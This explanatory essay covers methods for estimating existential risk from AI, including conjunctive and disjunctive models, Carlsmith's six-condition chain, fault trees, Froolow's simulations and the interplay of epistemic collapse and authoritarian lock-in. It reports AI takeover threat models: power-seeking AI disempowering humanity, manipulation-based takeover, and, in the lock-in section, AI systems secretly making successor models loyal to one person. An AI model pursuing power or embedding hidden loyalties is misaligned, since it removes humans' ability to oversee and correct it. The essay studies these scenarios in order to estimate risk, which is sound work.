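A causal model splits each catastrophe into the events that would lead to it, so an estimator can see which events several catastrophes share. Two catastrophes might both depend on governments reacting too slowly, for example, and an estimator could not tell this from a list with one probability for each.

The simplest models join conditions with "and" or "or". Catastrophe requires every condition in a conjunctive ("and") model, but only one in a disjunctive ("or") model. According to the EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, catastrophe can therefore be no more likely than the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and no less likely than the most likely condition in a disjunctive one. People who study the risk from AI disagree about which kind of model fits it.

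### Carlsmith's six conditions

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position, and listed six conditions that would all have to hold for them to cause one.

| Condition | Probability if the earlier conditions hold | Probability that all conditions hold so far |
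|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
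| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them is correct even if the conditions are closely related. Multiplying six marginal probabilities in the same way would be a mistake.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new probabilities for the six conditions. Modest increases in several probabilities can double the product. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, would do so.

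### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, took the opposite view. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that humanity survives only if many things go right, so any one of many separate failures would be enough for ruin. For instance, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment in time, and the organisation that builds AGI has to recognise warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

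Conjunctive and disjunctive descriptions of a risk are logically interchangeable. If catastrophe requires both A and B, humanity is safe if either does not happen. We could rewrite Carlsmith's six conditions for catastrophe as six ways to avoid it, and the risk would still be 5.1%. Whichever description we use, we can't tell how large a risk is until we assign the probabilities.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about those probabilities. A commenter on Soares's post objected that it assumes a rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith gives the corresponding step only a 40% probability. Changing that to 100% would raise his total from 5.1% to 12.8%, so disagreement about this step explains some of the gap but far from all of it.

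Soares accepts that the things that must go right are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. This limits how much a long list of problems can reduce the chance of survival. If humanity had a 10% chance of being competent enough to solve them all, its chance of survival would be at least 10%, however many problems Soares listed.

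A single step can also contain alternatives. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans for any of several reasons, such as its speed or its mathematical ability. If five such advantages were independent and each had a 50% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be 97%. This supports giving that step a high probability, but whether the AI would then seize control is a separate step that needs its own estimate.

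### One AI project or many

Another argument accepts part of each view. It treats the risk from any one AI project as conjunctive and the risk from all projects together as disjunctive. Its author gives these probabilities for the first project to build AGI, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

- the AI pursues goals in a way that would give it reasons to take over if it were misaligned (35%)
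- its developers fail to align it (25%)
- it gains access to resources in the outside world (75%)
- it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe (80%)

The product is 5.25%, so the first project would probably not end in disaster. But other projects will follow, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The author puts the risk from all of them at about 25%.

If the projects were independent and equally dangerous, the total risk would be 24% for five projects and 66% for twenty. The author expects very many projects, but expects later ones to be safer and their outcomes to be highly correlated.

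The correlation could greatly affect the total risk. Suppose all developers use the same methods, so the first two conditions hold either for every project or for none. The total risk could not exceed 35% × 25%, or 8.75%, however many projects there were. An estimator who treated the projects as independent would miss this limit.

### Combining "and" with "or"

Models of most catastrophes need both conjunctive and disjunctive structure. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if A and B are both true, or if C is true. An estimator can write any set of scenarios in this form by listing the conditions each scenario requires and joining the lists with "or".

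Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's model of extinction is a short list of this kind. It multiplies the probabilities of the three stages by which they classify extinction risks:

P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(becomes global | starts) × P(reaches everyone | starts and becomes global)

Defence in depth gives each stage its own layer of protection. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Halving the probability of failure at any one layer halves the risk from that disaster.

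Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, extends the model to several independent disasters, each with its own layers:

p = 1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that layer j fails against disaster i. The inner product, taken over j, gives the risk from one disaster, and the rest is the usual formula for combining independent risks. Howes is unsure how many extinction risks pass through layers like these.

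The assumption of independence is also doubtful because surviving different disasters may depend on the same last layer of defence. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which parts of the world could best withstand seven hazards, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics. The same advantages recur across the hazards, notably geographic isolation, the ability to grow enough food and good government. If remote islands could not feed themselves after a nuclear war, they might also be unable to after a pandemic.

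### A small fault tree

Engineers represent such cases with a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches into the combinations of events that could cause it. This one uses invented probabilities, which are deliberately large to make the error easy to see:

- Humanity dies out if either of these branches happens.
  - An engineered pandemic kills everyone on the continents (50%), and the remote islands cannot sustain a population (20%).
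  - A nuclear war does the same (40%), and the remote islands cannot sustain a population (20%).

Suppose the pandemic, the war and the failure of the islands are independent. The pandemic branch then has a probability of 10% and the war branch 8%. Treating the branches as independent gives a total of 17.2%, which is wrong because both branches include the same event, the failure of the islands.

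The estimator gets the right answer by considering the shared event first. If the islands can sustain a population, humanity survives. If they can't, humanity survives only by avoiding both the pandemic and the war. The probability of avoiding both is 50% × 60% = 30%, which leaves a 70% chance that humanity doesn't survive. There is a 20% chance that the islands can't sustain a population, so the overall risk is 20% × 70% = 14%.

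The same mistake understates the probability that both branches happen. Multiplying 10% by 8% gives 0.8%, but the correct figure is 20% × 50% × 40%, or 4%.

The corrected tree still assumes that the islands would be no more likely to fail after both disasters than after one. If having both raised the islands' chance of failure from 20% to 40%, the total would be 18%, higher than the original wrong answer. Anyone estimating the total therefore has to ask how the shared layer would perform under each combination of disasters.

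### Why dependence can raise or lower the risk

Positive dependence between events makes a catastrophe that requires all of them more likely and a catastrophe that requires only one of them less likely, provided that each event's own probability stays the same. Suppose two events each have a probability of 50%. If they are independent, there is a 25% chance that both occur and a 75% chance that at least one does. If they always occur together, both chances are 50%.

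| What catastrophe requires | If the events are independent | If the second has an 80% chance given the first |
|---|---|---|
| Both events | 25% | 40% |
| Either event | 75% | 60% |

Overlap between alternatives lowers the total risk, as it did for Ord's list, but when a pathway needs two events, overlap between them makes the pathway more likely. Someone who assumes the two events are independent will therefore underestimate the risk from that pathway.

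### Do long chains understate risk?

Critics of models like Carlsmith's warn of the multi-stage fallacy, in which dividing an event into many steps makes it seem less likely than it is.

People may estimate each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If six steps each have a marginal probability of 50%, multiplying them gives 1.6%. But if each step after the first has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the correct answer is 16%. People may also be reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. Ten steps at 99% each multiply to 90%, while ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%.

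A chain can also leave out routes to the same catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledged that someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second condition requires, or deploy it by accident. Carlsmith thought the power-seeking scenarios that did not fit all six conditions might add a percentage point or two.

One critic objected to the result itself, because a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that the catastrophe will not happen by 2070, which is a lot for something so poorly understood. But ignorance does not make every event 50% likely. If an urn contains equal numbers of balls in seventeen colours, including magenta, someone who knows nothing else should be about 94% confident that the next ball will not be magenta. Carlsmith was also unsure of the estimate and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%.

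Carlsmith mainly replied that refusing to divide an event into steps can hide how many things would have to happen. Forecasters often use such steps to correct a tendency to expect too much change. A long list of alternative routes can also mislead, because if each sounds plausible, disaster may seem almost certain. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer steps, and also in terms of what would have to be true for the catastrophe not to happen.

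The charge is a good reason to check a chain, but not to avoid using one. An estimator can re-estimate each probability assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The chain also needs an extra branch for catastrophes that bypass it, because adding more steps to the original chain would not account for them. If that branch adds two percentage points to Carlsmith's 5.1%, the risk is about 7%.

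### Froolow's simulations

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow argued that AI risk was probably much lower than most people in the field believed. Froolow borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to "dissolve" the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of aliens.

Froolow asked 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk to estimate the probabilities of steps similar to Carlsmith's. Each of 5,000 simulations then took, for each step, the answer of one randomly chosen person and multiplied these answers together. The survey assumed that somebody would invent AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe, so the results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

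The average result was about 9.6%, but just over half of the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the product small however high the answers for the other steps are. About 5% of the simulations gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does.

That choice of average matters more than the simulations. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 30% or 0.3%. Across 1,000 worlds of each kind, we would expect catastrophes in about 303 of the 2,000, or 15%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives only 3.5%. That method can work well for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event, but it does not give the overall probability when the true risk might be either of two values. If the simulations represent different worlds we might live in, the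 figure to use in a total is 9.6%.

Sampling the answer to each step separately also distorts the average when people's answers are correlated. For example, an optimist might give all six steps 10%, for a total of one in a million, while a pessimist gives them all 99%, for a total of 94%. The average of their totals is 47%. If each step instead takes its answer from one of the two at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the simulated people are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, unlike either real person.

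Froolow called this the strongest objection to the analysis, but found only limited correlation between the survey answers. The average risk was about 17% when each person's answers were kept together, compared with 9.6% when the simulations mixed answers from different people. Froolow thought this difference was acceptable when the uncertainty covered at least a factor of ten, and noted that missing answers accounted for some of the difference. Still, an error of seven percentage points would be large in an estimate of total existential risk.

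Whether to keep the correlation depends on its source. Mixing some people's answers with other people's might remove a bias if they are gloomy about everything. But if they are pessimistic because they expect AI to be extremely powerful, which would make several steps more likely at once, mixing leaves out a real common cause.

### Froolow's second model

In 2023 Froolow published a follow-up about the structure of the model, using the same survey. Carlsmith's chain includes no dates, so Froolow modeled which would come first, an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe or a solution to alignment. With this change, the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

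The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if there was one, in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always show the solution arriving too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and the simulations included their views.

The total risk fell by less than the risk from AI, because some of the futures that avoided an AI catastrophe ended in a different one, such as a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian state. Froolow also treated alignment as a single discovery that would remove the danger completely, and acknowledged that this was probably unrealistic. The new structure was useful for studying delay, but less flexible than Carlsmith's for questions that do not depend on dates.

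### A model that compares different views

In 2023, Martin, Chrisman and Englander built an interactive model of AI risk that lets users compare Carlsmith's estimates with those of reviewers of his report. Users can also enter their own probabilities and decide how much weight to give broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology.

The model also shows why Froolow's low headline estimate can mislead. When Martin, Chrisman and Englander added more and more uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average hardly changed. The median fell only because they were less sure of the inputs, which doesn't make the world safer. If they had instead multiplied the probabilities of things that must go right for humanity to survive, the same uncertainty would have lowered the median chance of survival and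 made catastrophe look more likely.

The Fermi paradox differs from the risk of an AI catastrophe, which is an average over the possibilities. The paradox concerns the chance that there are no other civilisations, and that chance depends on how the possibilities are spread. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none.

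Their model assumes that errors in the six estimates are independent. A later workshop on the model found other difficulties. For example, even if safe AI is hard to build, some developers might succeed and use their systems to defend against dangerous ones. Estimates of the chance of a takeover therefore have to average over worlds with and without such defenders. The step about a trillion dollars of damage also fits poorly with a quiet takeover by manipulation, which might do little visible damage until it was complete.

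A Bayesian network can represent such differences as separate events. It is a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. For each event, the estimator supplies its probability under every combination of its direct causes. Ten yes-or-no events would require 1,023 probabilities if we knew nothing about how they were related. If no event has more than two direct causes, 40 or fewer are enough. This reduction is valid only if the missing arrows represent a lack of direct influence.

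### Mapping pathways without numbers

An estimator can also map the pathways before choosing probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways for six risks, including cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, and geopolitical conflict. Each map traces an example scenario from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

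Chin's maps are meant to help people find places to intervene, not to measure the risks. Each example scenario is only one route to a catastrophe, so its probability can't be used as the probability of the whole category. The six categories can also overlap. For example, a geopolitical conflict might begin with a cyberattack.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, organisational failures and competition between developers could lead to an existential catastrophe. It does not assume that these pathways are mutually exclusive or independent. For example, competition may weaken safeguards that would otherwise prevent misuse.

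They also reject a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors. Such a formula would give zero risk if any factor were zero, but an AI with no autonomy could still help a malicious person make a weapon. So each pathway needs its own list of necessary conditions.

To calculate the total, Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that do not:

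P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome | catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

The last term covers futures such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. To use invented figures, if a catastrophe has a 10% chance and 30% of catastrophes lead to an existential outcome, catastrophes contribute 3% to the total risk. A further 2% chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe would bring the total to 5%. A model of only sudden catastrophes would miss two-fifths of that risk.

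Even the 30% is hard to calculate from separate estimates. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, an 85% chance of avoiding permanent collapse and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives a 65% chance of avoiding all three. But the outcomes can overlap and share causes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Sienicki and Sienicki identify which probabilities are needed but give no numerical estimates of their own.

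### When a causal model is worth building

A causal model is most useful when one decision would affect several risks. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes how measures against one AI scenario can make another worse. For example, restricting access to powerful AI might prevent misuse but could also concentrate power in a government or a few companies. Suppose these restrictions cut the misuse risk from 6% to 3% but raised the risk of permanent rule by a small group from 2% to 4%. If the two outcomes exclude each other, the total risk falls by one percentage point. Changing only the misuse entry in a table would give a fall of three points.

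A model is also worth building when catastrophes share an important cause or safeguard, or when people disagree about the total and want to find out why. If two people agree on five of Carlsmith's conditions, they can concentrate on the sixth. A table is usually enough when the risks are small and have little effect on one another.

More detail does not help if nobody has any basis for the extra probabilities. Someone who can only guess that a risk is about 5% does not learn more by inventing six probabilities with a product of 5.14%, because the extra decimal places come from the multiplication. Trying a few different structures and comparing their answers is better. If one gives 2% and another 20%, the estimator should report both and explain which assumption makes the difference.

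An ordinary Bayesian network can't contain a loop. To model feedback, where A makes B more likely and B then makes A more likely, the estimator has to divide time into periods. A in one decade can then affect B in the next, which can affect A in the decade after that.

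## Work through a reinforcing pair, epistemic collapse and authoritarian lock-in

Epistemic collapse and authoritarian lock-in could each make the other more likely. A society that can't agree on basic facts may be unable to stop somebody from seizing power, and a ruler who has seized power can stop people from establishing the facts. One future may contain both, so it is easy to count that future twice when combining the two risks.

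### How to tell whether either has happened

People disagree about a great deal even in healthy democracies, so epistemic collapse requires more than disagreement. An estimator can test for collapse with questions that have definite answers, such as who won an election or how many people died in an epidemic. The estimator checks whether rival groups eventually accept the same answer and whether officials who were wrong change course. If this does not happen on most important questions for many years, the society has probably lost the ability to correct its errors.

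A society can fail this test in two ways. It may be fragmented, so that each group has its own version of the facts, or a government may impose a single false account that most people repeat and nobody can safely correct. The two conditions should have separate probabilities, because a fragmented society may be hard for anyone to rule.

The test for authoritarian lock-in is to list the ways rulers lose power and check that each is practically closed. Abolishing elections is not enough, because regime insiders remove most authoritarian leaders, for example in coups (Yoo and Moon, 2025, *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*). The list should also include revolts, defeat by a foreign power, and death without a like-minded successor.

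Researchers disagree about how to define "lock-in". *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, quotes one under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) objects that the word suggests a state nobody can leave, which excludes societies whose rulers could change them but never will. It prefers a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls sharply. Under this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree and can happen long before a regime takes its final form.

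Neither outcome is automatically an existential catastrophe. A secure dictatorship in one country leaves other countries free, and a worldwide one counts only if it destroys most of what humanity could have achieved. Epistemic collapse counts only if it is worldwide and something keeps preventing recovery. People have strong reasons to find out which medicines work and which bridges are safe, so a collapse would probably not last for thousands of years by itself. It could last that long if a ruler punished anyone who corrected an error, or if people depended on unreliable AI and nobody still had the skill to check its answers.

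### How losing shared facts could entrench a ruler

Voters can punish a bad government only if they know roughly what it did. Courts need evidence that both sides will accept, and opponents of a ruler need to know that other people share their complaint. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that disinformation could make it harder for existing institutions to use tools such as laws against monopolies to stop a few people from gaining too much power.

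This could happen without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought imagines a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar thinks journalists and the Supreme Court may be more important checks on power than the general public, so it matters a great deal how they will get their information in 10 or 20 years.

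The best statistical evidence comes from *Disinformation and Regime Survival* (2024), which covers 148 countries from 2000 to 2022. In that sample, democracies whose governments spread more disinformation were more likely to begin moving towards autocracy, and autocracies with more government disinformation were less likely to begin moving towards democracy.

These results fit a reinforcing pair, but they support it less than they might seem to. The study measures what governments disseminate, not whether a society can still establish facts. A leader who plans to weaken democracy may start by lying to the public, in which case the leader's ambition causes both the disinformation and the autocracy. The autocracies in the data were also not locked in.

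Many autocracies are still reversible. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 in its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). In its data for 2024, it found 19 countries where democracy was growing stronger. Twelve of them had started as autocracies, and nine of those twelve had become democracies. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's Staffan Lindberg thinks the present wave of autocratisation is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually leads to less consolidated rule. An estimator using V-Dem's figures would therefore still need a separate probability that an autocracy becomes permanent.

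### How an entrenched ruler could destroy shared facts

There is more direct evidence that would-be autocrats attack the means of correcting errors. V-Dem finds that freedom of expression has been their most common target over the past 25 years. In 2024, 45 countries were becoming more autocratic. Their governments' preferred method was media censorship, and half of them were also spreading more disinformation. Lindberg says that would-be autocrats often attack freedom of expression first. This suggests that in many countries the loop begins with a politician who wants more power, before the public has lost the ability to tell what is true.

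Turkey's government reaches nearly everyone with its account of politics through television, but doesn't persuade everyone of it. Review of Democracy's *Why Misinformation Thrives in Autocracies* (2025) reports that 61% of government supporters and 49% of opposition supporters watch television daily for political news. Government supporters choose pro-government channels 80% of the time, and opposition and independent voters often see those channels too. Most citizens (63%) never read newspapers for political news. Many people doubted the claim that the opposition had ties to terrorists. They more readily believed a partly true but inaccurate claim about the opposition's support for LGBTQI causes.

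Surveillance can silence people without persuading them. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. People may also censor themselves because they think somebody might be watching, even if nobody is. Errors then go uncorrected even though many people privately know the truth. A society might recover quickly from this kind of collapse if the regime fell, but it would need much longer if people had forgotten how to check facts.

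### What could break the loop

Rulers themselves need to know how large the harvest was, whether the army is loyal and which minister is planning a coup. Frightened officials will hide bad news, and a ruler who has destroyed the free press has no other way to find out. Since insiders are the main threat to most autocrats, this ignorance can be fatal. Rulers therefore have a reason to tolerate some honest reporting, and those who don't might eventually lose power.

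But a ruler can try to stay informed while misleading others. Yoo and Moon study how autocrats use online disinformation against rivals within the elite, the people most able to remove them. If this works, the plotters do not know whom to trust, while the ruler knows who they are. AI surveillance could widen this gap if the ruler's own systems have reliable sources, but they might not. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that AI systems that repeat and spread one another's reports could pollute the primary sources on which both people and other AI systems rely. A ruler who depends on AI advice could then be as badly misinformed as the public.

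Confusion can also prevent anyone from consolidating power. Soldiers and officials obey a new ruler partly because they expect everyone else to obey. If nobody can tell whether an order is genuine, or if each faction believes that a different person won the election, power may be split among several weak rulers. This protection could be temporary. Bales suggests that AI might first weaken states, making authoritarian coups possible, and that the new regimes might then become strong. People exhausted by disorder might also welcome a ruler who promised to end it.

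Hadshar adds that extremely bad information might be less dangerous than moderately bad information, because people might stop using AI systems altogether and so avoid some of the worst outcomes. But Hadshar worries that the decline won't be obvious enough to make people stop. Events may also move so fast that people have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention.

If that is right, the chance of lock-in rises and then falls as a society becomes less able to tell what is true. To use invented numbers, it might be 5% in a healthy society, 25% in a badly misinformed one and 15% in complete confusion. An estimator who asked only about complete confusion would miss the stage where lock-in is most likely, so it would be better to ask about all three.

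### AI, persuasion and dependence

AI could make a society worse at telling what is true by persuading people of falsehoods, and evidence that it can persuade is growing. Bales reviewed the research in early 2025 and found that text from language models was roughly as persuasive as text by humans, but that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies in which tailoring a message to its reader increased persuasion by about 3 percentage points and others in which it made little or no difference. Training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive. The report adds that ordinary training on users' feedback may accidentally reward manipulation.

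A gain of 3 points could decide a close election, but people could still find out who won unless they had lost their means of checking what they hear. Dependence on AI may threaten those means more than persuasion does. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who accept a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. Offloading a belief about where to shop has few consequences. The danger is greater when offloaded beliefs change the beliefs connected to them, because one wrong answer can then lead to many others. If millions of people rely on the same few models, they may also make the same mistakes and have nobody nearby who would notice.

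Depending on AI might make people less able to notice errors, but researchers have not shown that this is happening on a large scale. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which people who often used AI tools did worse at critical thinking, though this may be partly because people who are worse at it use AI more. Researchers also have not established that giving AI systems human-like features causes people to keep handing their thinking over to them. Establishing this would take controlled studies that follow the same people over time.

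*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) argues that persuasion, dependence and feedback between people and AI systems probably amplify one another. It finds that the feedback is already making ideas more uniform and may also lead to fragmentation. Uniformity seems more useful to a ruler than fragmentation, because the ruler could shape what everyone believes by controlling a few models. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that institutions may also become worse at registering and responding to what the public wants. A government might then ignore its citizens without having decided to.

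AI could also strengthen a society's ability to correct errors. Yang and colleagues think it could improve people's understanding more than any earlier technology, though not by default. Hadshar hopes for AI tools that help people make sense of events, but points out that a tool that helps citizens coordinate would also help people coordinate a coup. The research therefore gives good reasons to expect AI to change the risk of epistemic collapse, but no basis for a precise probability.

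### Could AI make rule permanent?

Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states have needed human police and soldiers, who could disobey orders or let others overthrow the government. States have also needed taxes and skilled workers. In South Korea and Taiwan, they argue, the need to educate people and give them legal rights helped bring about democracy after two generations. A state that could rely on AI for soldiers, officials and revenue would have less reason to make such concessions. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

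AI could also enable a takeover that needs no epistemic collapse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company replaces the staff with obedient AI systems. These systems secretly make the next generation of AI loyal to that person, and each generation does the same for its successor. If governments and armies then adopt the systems, that person could seize power even if the public is well informed about everything except the hidden loyalty. This pathway is one reason the probability of lock-in without a collapse should not be close to zero.

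A takeover is not yet lock-in, because the ruler will eventually die and the regime may change. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a dominant world power might use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the police and army, or builds police and military AI systems that obey the constitution.
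3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that the systems in use have not drifted from their goals.

A ruler might also avoid death. In the essay's hypothetical example, Stalin copies his mind in the 1950s, and every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is a copy of him. Or a regime might design its subjects to approve of it. It would then not need to watch them, so an estimator who looked only for mass surveillance could miss the lock-in.

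Rival states are another traditional source of change, and a single world government would have no rivals, as Caplan pointed out. Hadshar adds that even several powers might remain in place permanently if they could use AI to enforce an agreement to divide the world between them, but is unsure whether this will be technically possible.

These arguments identify the main reasons regimes have fallen and describe a technology that could remove each one. They don't show that anyone will build all of these technologies, or that the technologies would work together for thousands of years. The constitution would last only as long as the AGI remained committed to it. 80,000 Hours, which published the profiles of stable totalitarianism, thinks lock-in is not particularly likely, because a regime would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. In *Weak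 point in “most important century”*, a proponent of the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years calls their own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Theories of accumulating harm

Several writers have described how moderate harms could combine into an existential catastrophe. Their theories help explain why people might fail to stop a decline that almost nobody wants, but each needs an extra assumption to explain why the decline would be permanent.

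Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative pathway is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then, AI has polluted public information, governments everywhere use mass surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on how to respond. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars. Epistemic decline could turn a serious but manageable emergency into a disaster in this way, although the scenario ends in general collapse rather than dictatorship.

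Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent, since survivors might still rebuild and worldwide connections might help them. In the scenario, irreversible collapse is only a potential outcome.

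Bales's "polycrisis" model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will be much worse together than apart, and the result will cause or constitute a catastrophe. The second claim rests mainly on harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms. Inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, wealthy people could protect themselves and do nothing about the wider harms, and disinformation could prevent agreement on what to do. Bales then describes three pathways to existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a gradual transfer of control to AI, and an AI takeover that meets less resistance than it would today.

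Bales treats permanence as a condition, writing that concentrated power might destroy humanity's potential if it persists in the long term. Bales also sets aside most of the ways AI could reduce these harms, because the aim is to explore how things could go badly wrong. The model supports adding a pathway to the list, but anyone estimating that pathway's probability would first have to consider the benefits of AI.

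Bales also mentions loops, such as disinformation that causes unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more receptive to disinformation. Such a loop does not necessarily run out of control. Suppose an initial shock does one unit of harm and each trip round the loop adds half as much harm as the one before. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches two units. If each trip adds a fraction r of the previous harm, and r is less than 1, the total is

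1/(1 − r)

If r is 90%, the harm levels off at ten times the original shock. For the harm to keep growing until something else stops it, r must be at least 100%. Bales therefore worries most about loops that weaken slowly or not at all. But nobody has measured r for epistemic decline and authoritarian rule, and r could change as people notice the danger and respond.

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* focuses on loops in which a threat weakens the ability to fight it. For example, a criminal gang that intimidates witnesses and bribes the police becomes harder to prosecute, which lets it intimidate and bribe more people. The essay distinguishes the abilities to understand a problem, act on it and coordinate with others. Epistemic collapse would directly damage understanding and coordination. Past a critical threshold, the victim can no longer recover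 without outside help, and it often crosses that threshold long before its final defeat.

The theory's claim of permanence depends on the threshold. The essay gives plausible examples, such as a cult member who has become too isolated to leave, but does not show that humanity has a comparable threshold or where it would be. In these examples, outsiders such as friends or the national police might also intervene. Nobody could rescue humanity as a whole, which makes a worldwide spiral more dangerous than a local one. The essay presents its claim that most existential risks involve such a spiral as a guess, and states, "We don't have a tight argument".

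Kulveit and colleagues' theory of gradual disempowerment is the most developed explanation of why people might be unable to regain control. As AI replaces human work in the economy, culture and the state, people lose influence over all three at once, and using one to protect their position in another can backfire. For instance, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would protect citizens from poverty but make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

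Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the disempowerment would be global and permanent. The loss of bargaining power makes this plausible but does not guarantee it. Every important state would also have to make the same transition, and citizens and officials would have to fail to reverse it while they still had some influence. The outcome would be authoritarian lock-in if a few owners of AI systems controlled the AI-driven institutions, but if no person controlled them, there would be no ruling group and the future would belong in its own category.

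### An invented example

An estimator can avoid conflating epistemic collapse with authoritarian lock-in by first estimating the probability of collapse, then the probability of lock-in if collapse happens and if it doesn't. All the numbers below are invented. "Lock-in" here means worldwide authoritarian rule bad enough and durable enough to be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a worldwide epistemic collapse has a 15% chance of happening this century. Lock-in has a 20% chance if there is a collapse and a 5% chance if there is not. The overall probability of lock-in is

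15% × 20% + 85% × 5% = 3% + 4.25% = 7.25%

Suppose also that 30% of collapses are permanent, whether or not lock-in follows. Permanent collapse then has a probability of 15% × 30%, or 4.5%. The chance of both permanent collapse and lock-in is 15% × 20% × 30%, or 0.9%. The probability of at least one permanent outcome is therefore

7.25% + 4.5% − 0.9% = 10.85%

Dividing the century into futures that exclude one another gives the same answer:

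| Future | Probability | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in without a collapse | 4.25% | Yes |
| Lock-in after a temporary collapse | 2.1% | Yes |
| Lock-in and a permanent collapse | 0.9% | Yes |
| Permanent collapse without lock-in | 3.6% | Yes |
| Temporary collapse without lock-in | 8.4% | No |
| Neither | 80.75% | No |

The 7.25% for lock-in already includes the 3% probability of "collapse then lock-in", so adding that sequence to the list as a third risk would count it again. The sum would be 7.25% + 4.5% + 3%, or 14.75%, which is 3.9 percentage points too high. It would count the 0.9% of futures with both lock-in and a permanent collapse three times.

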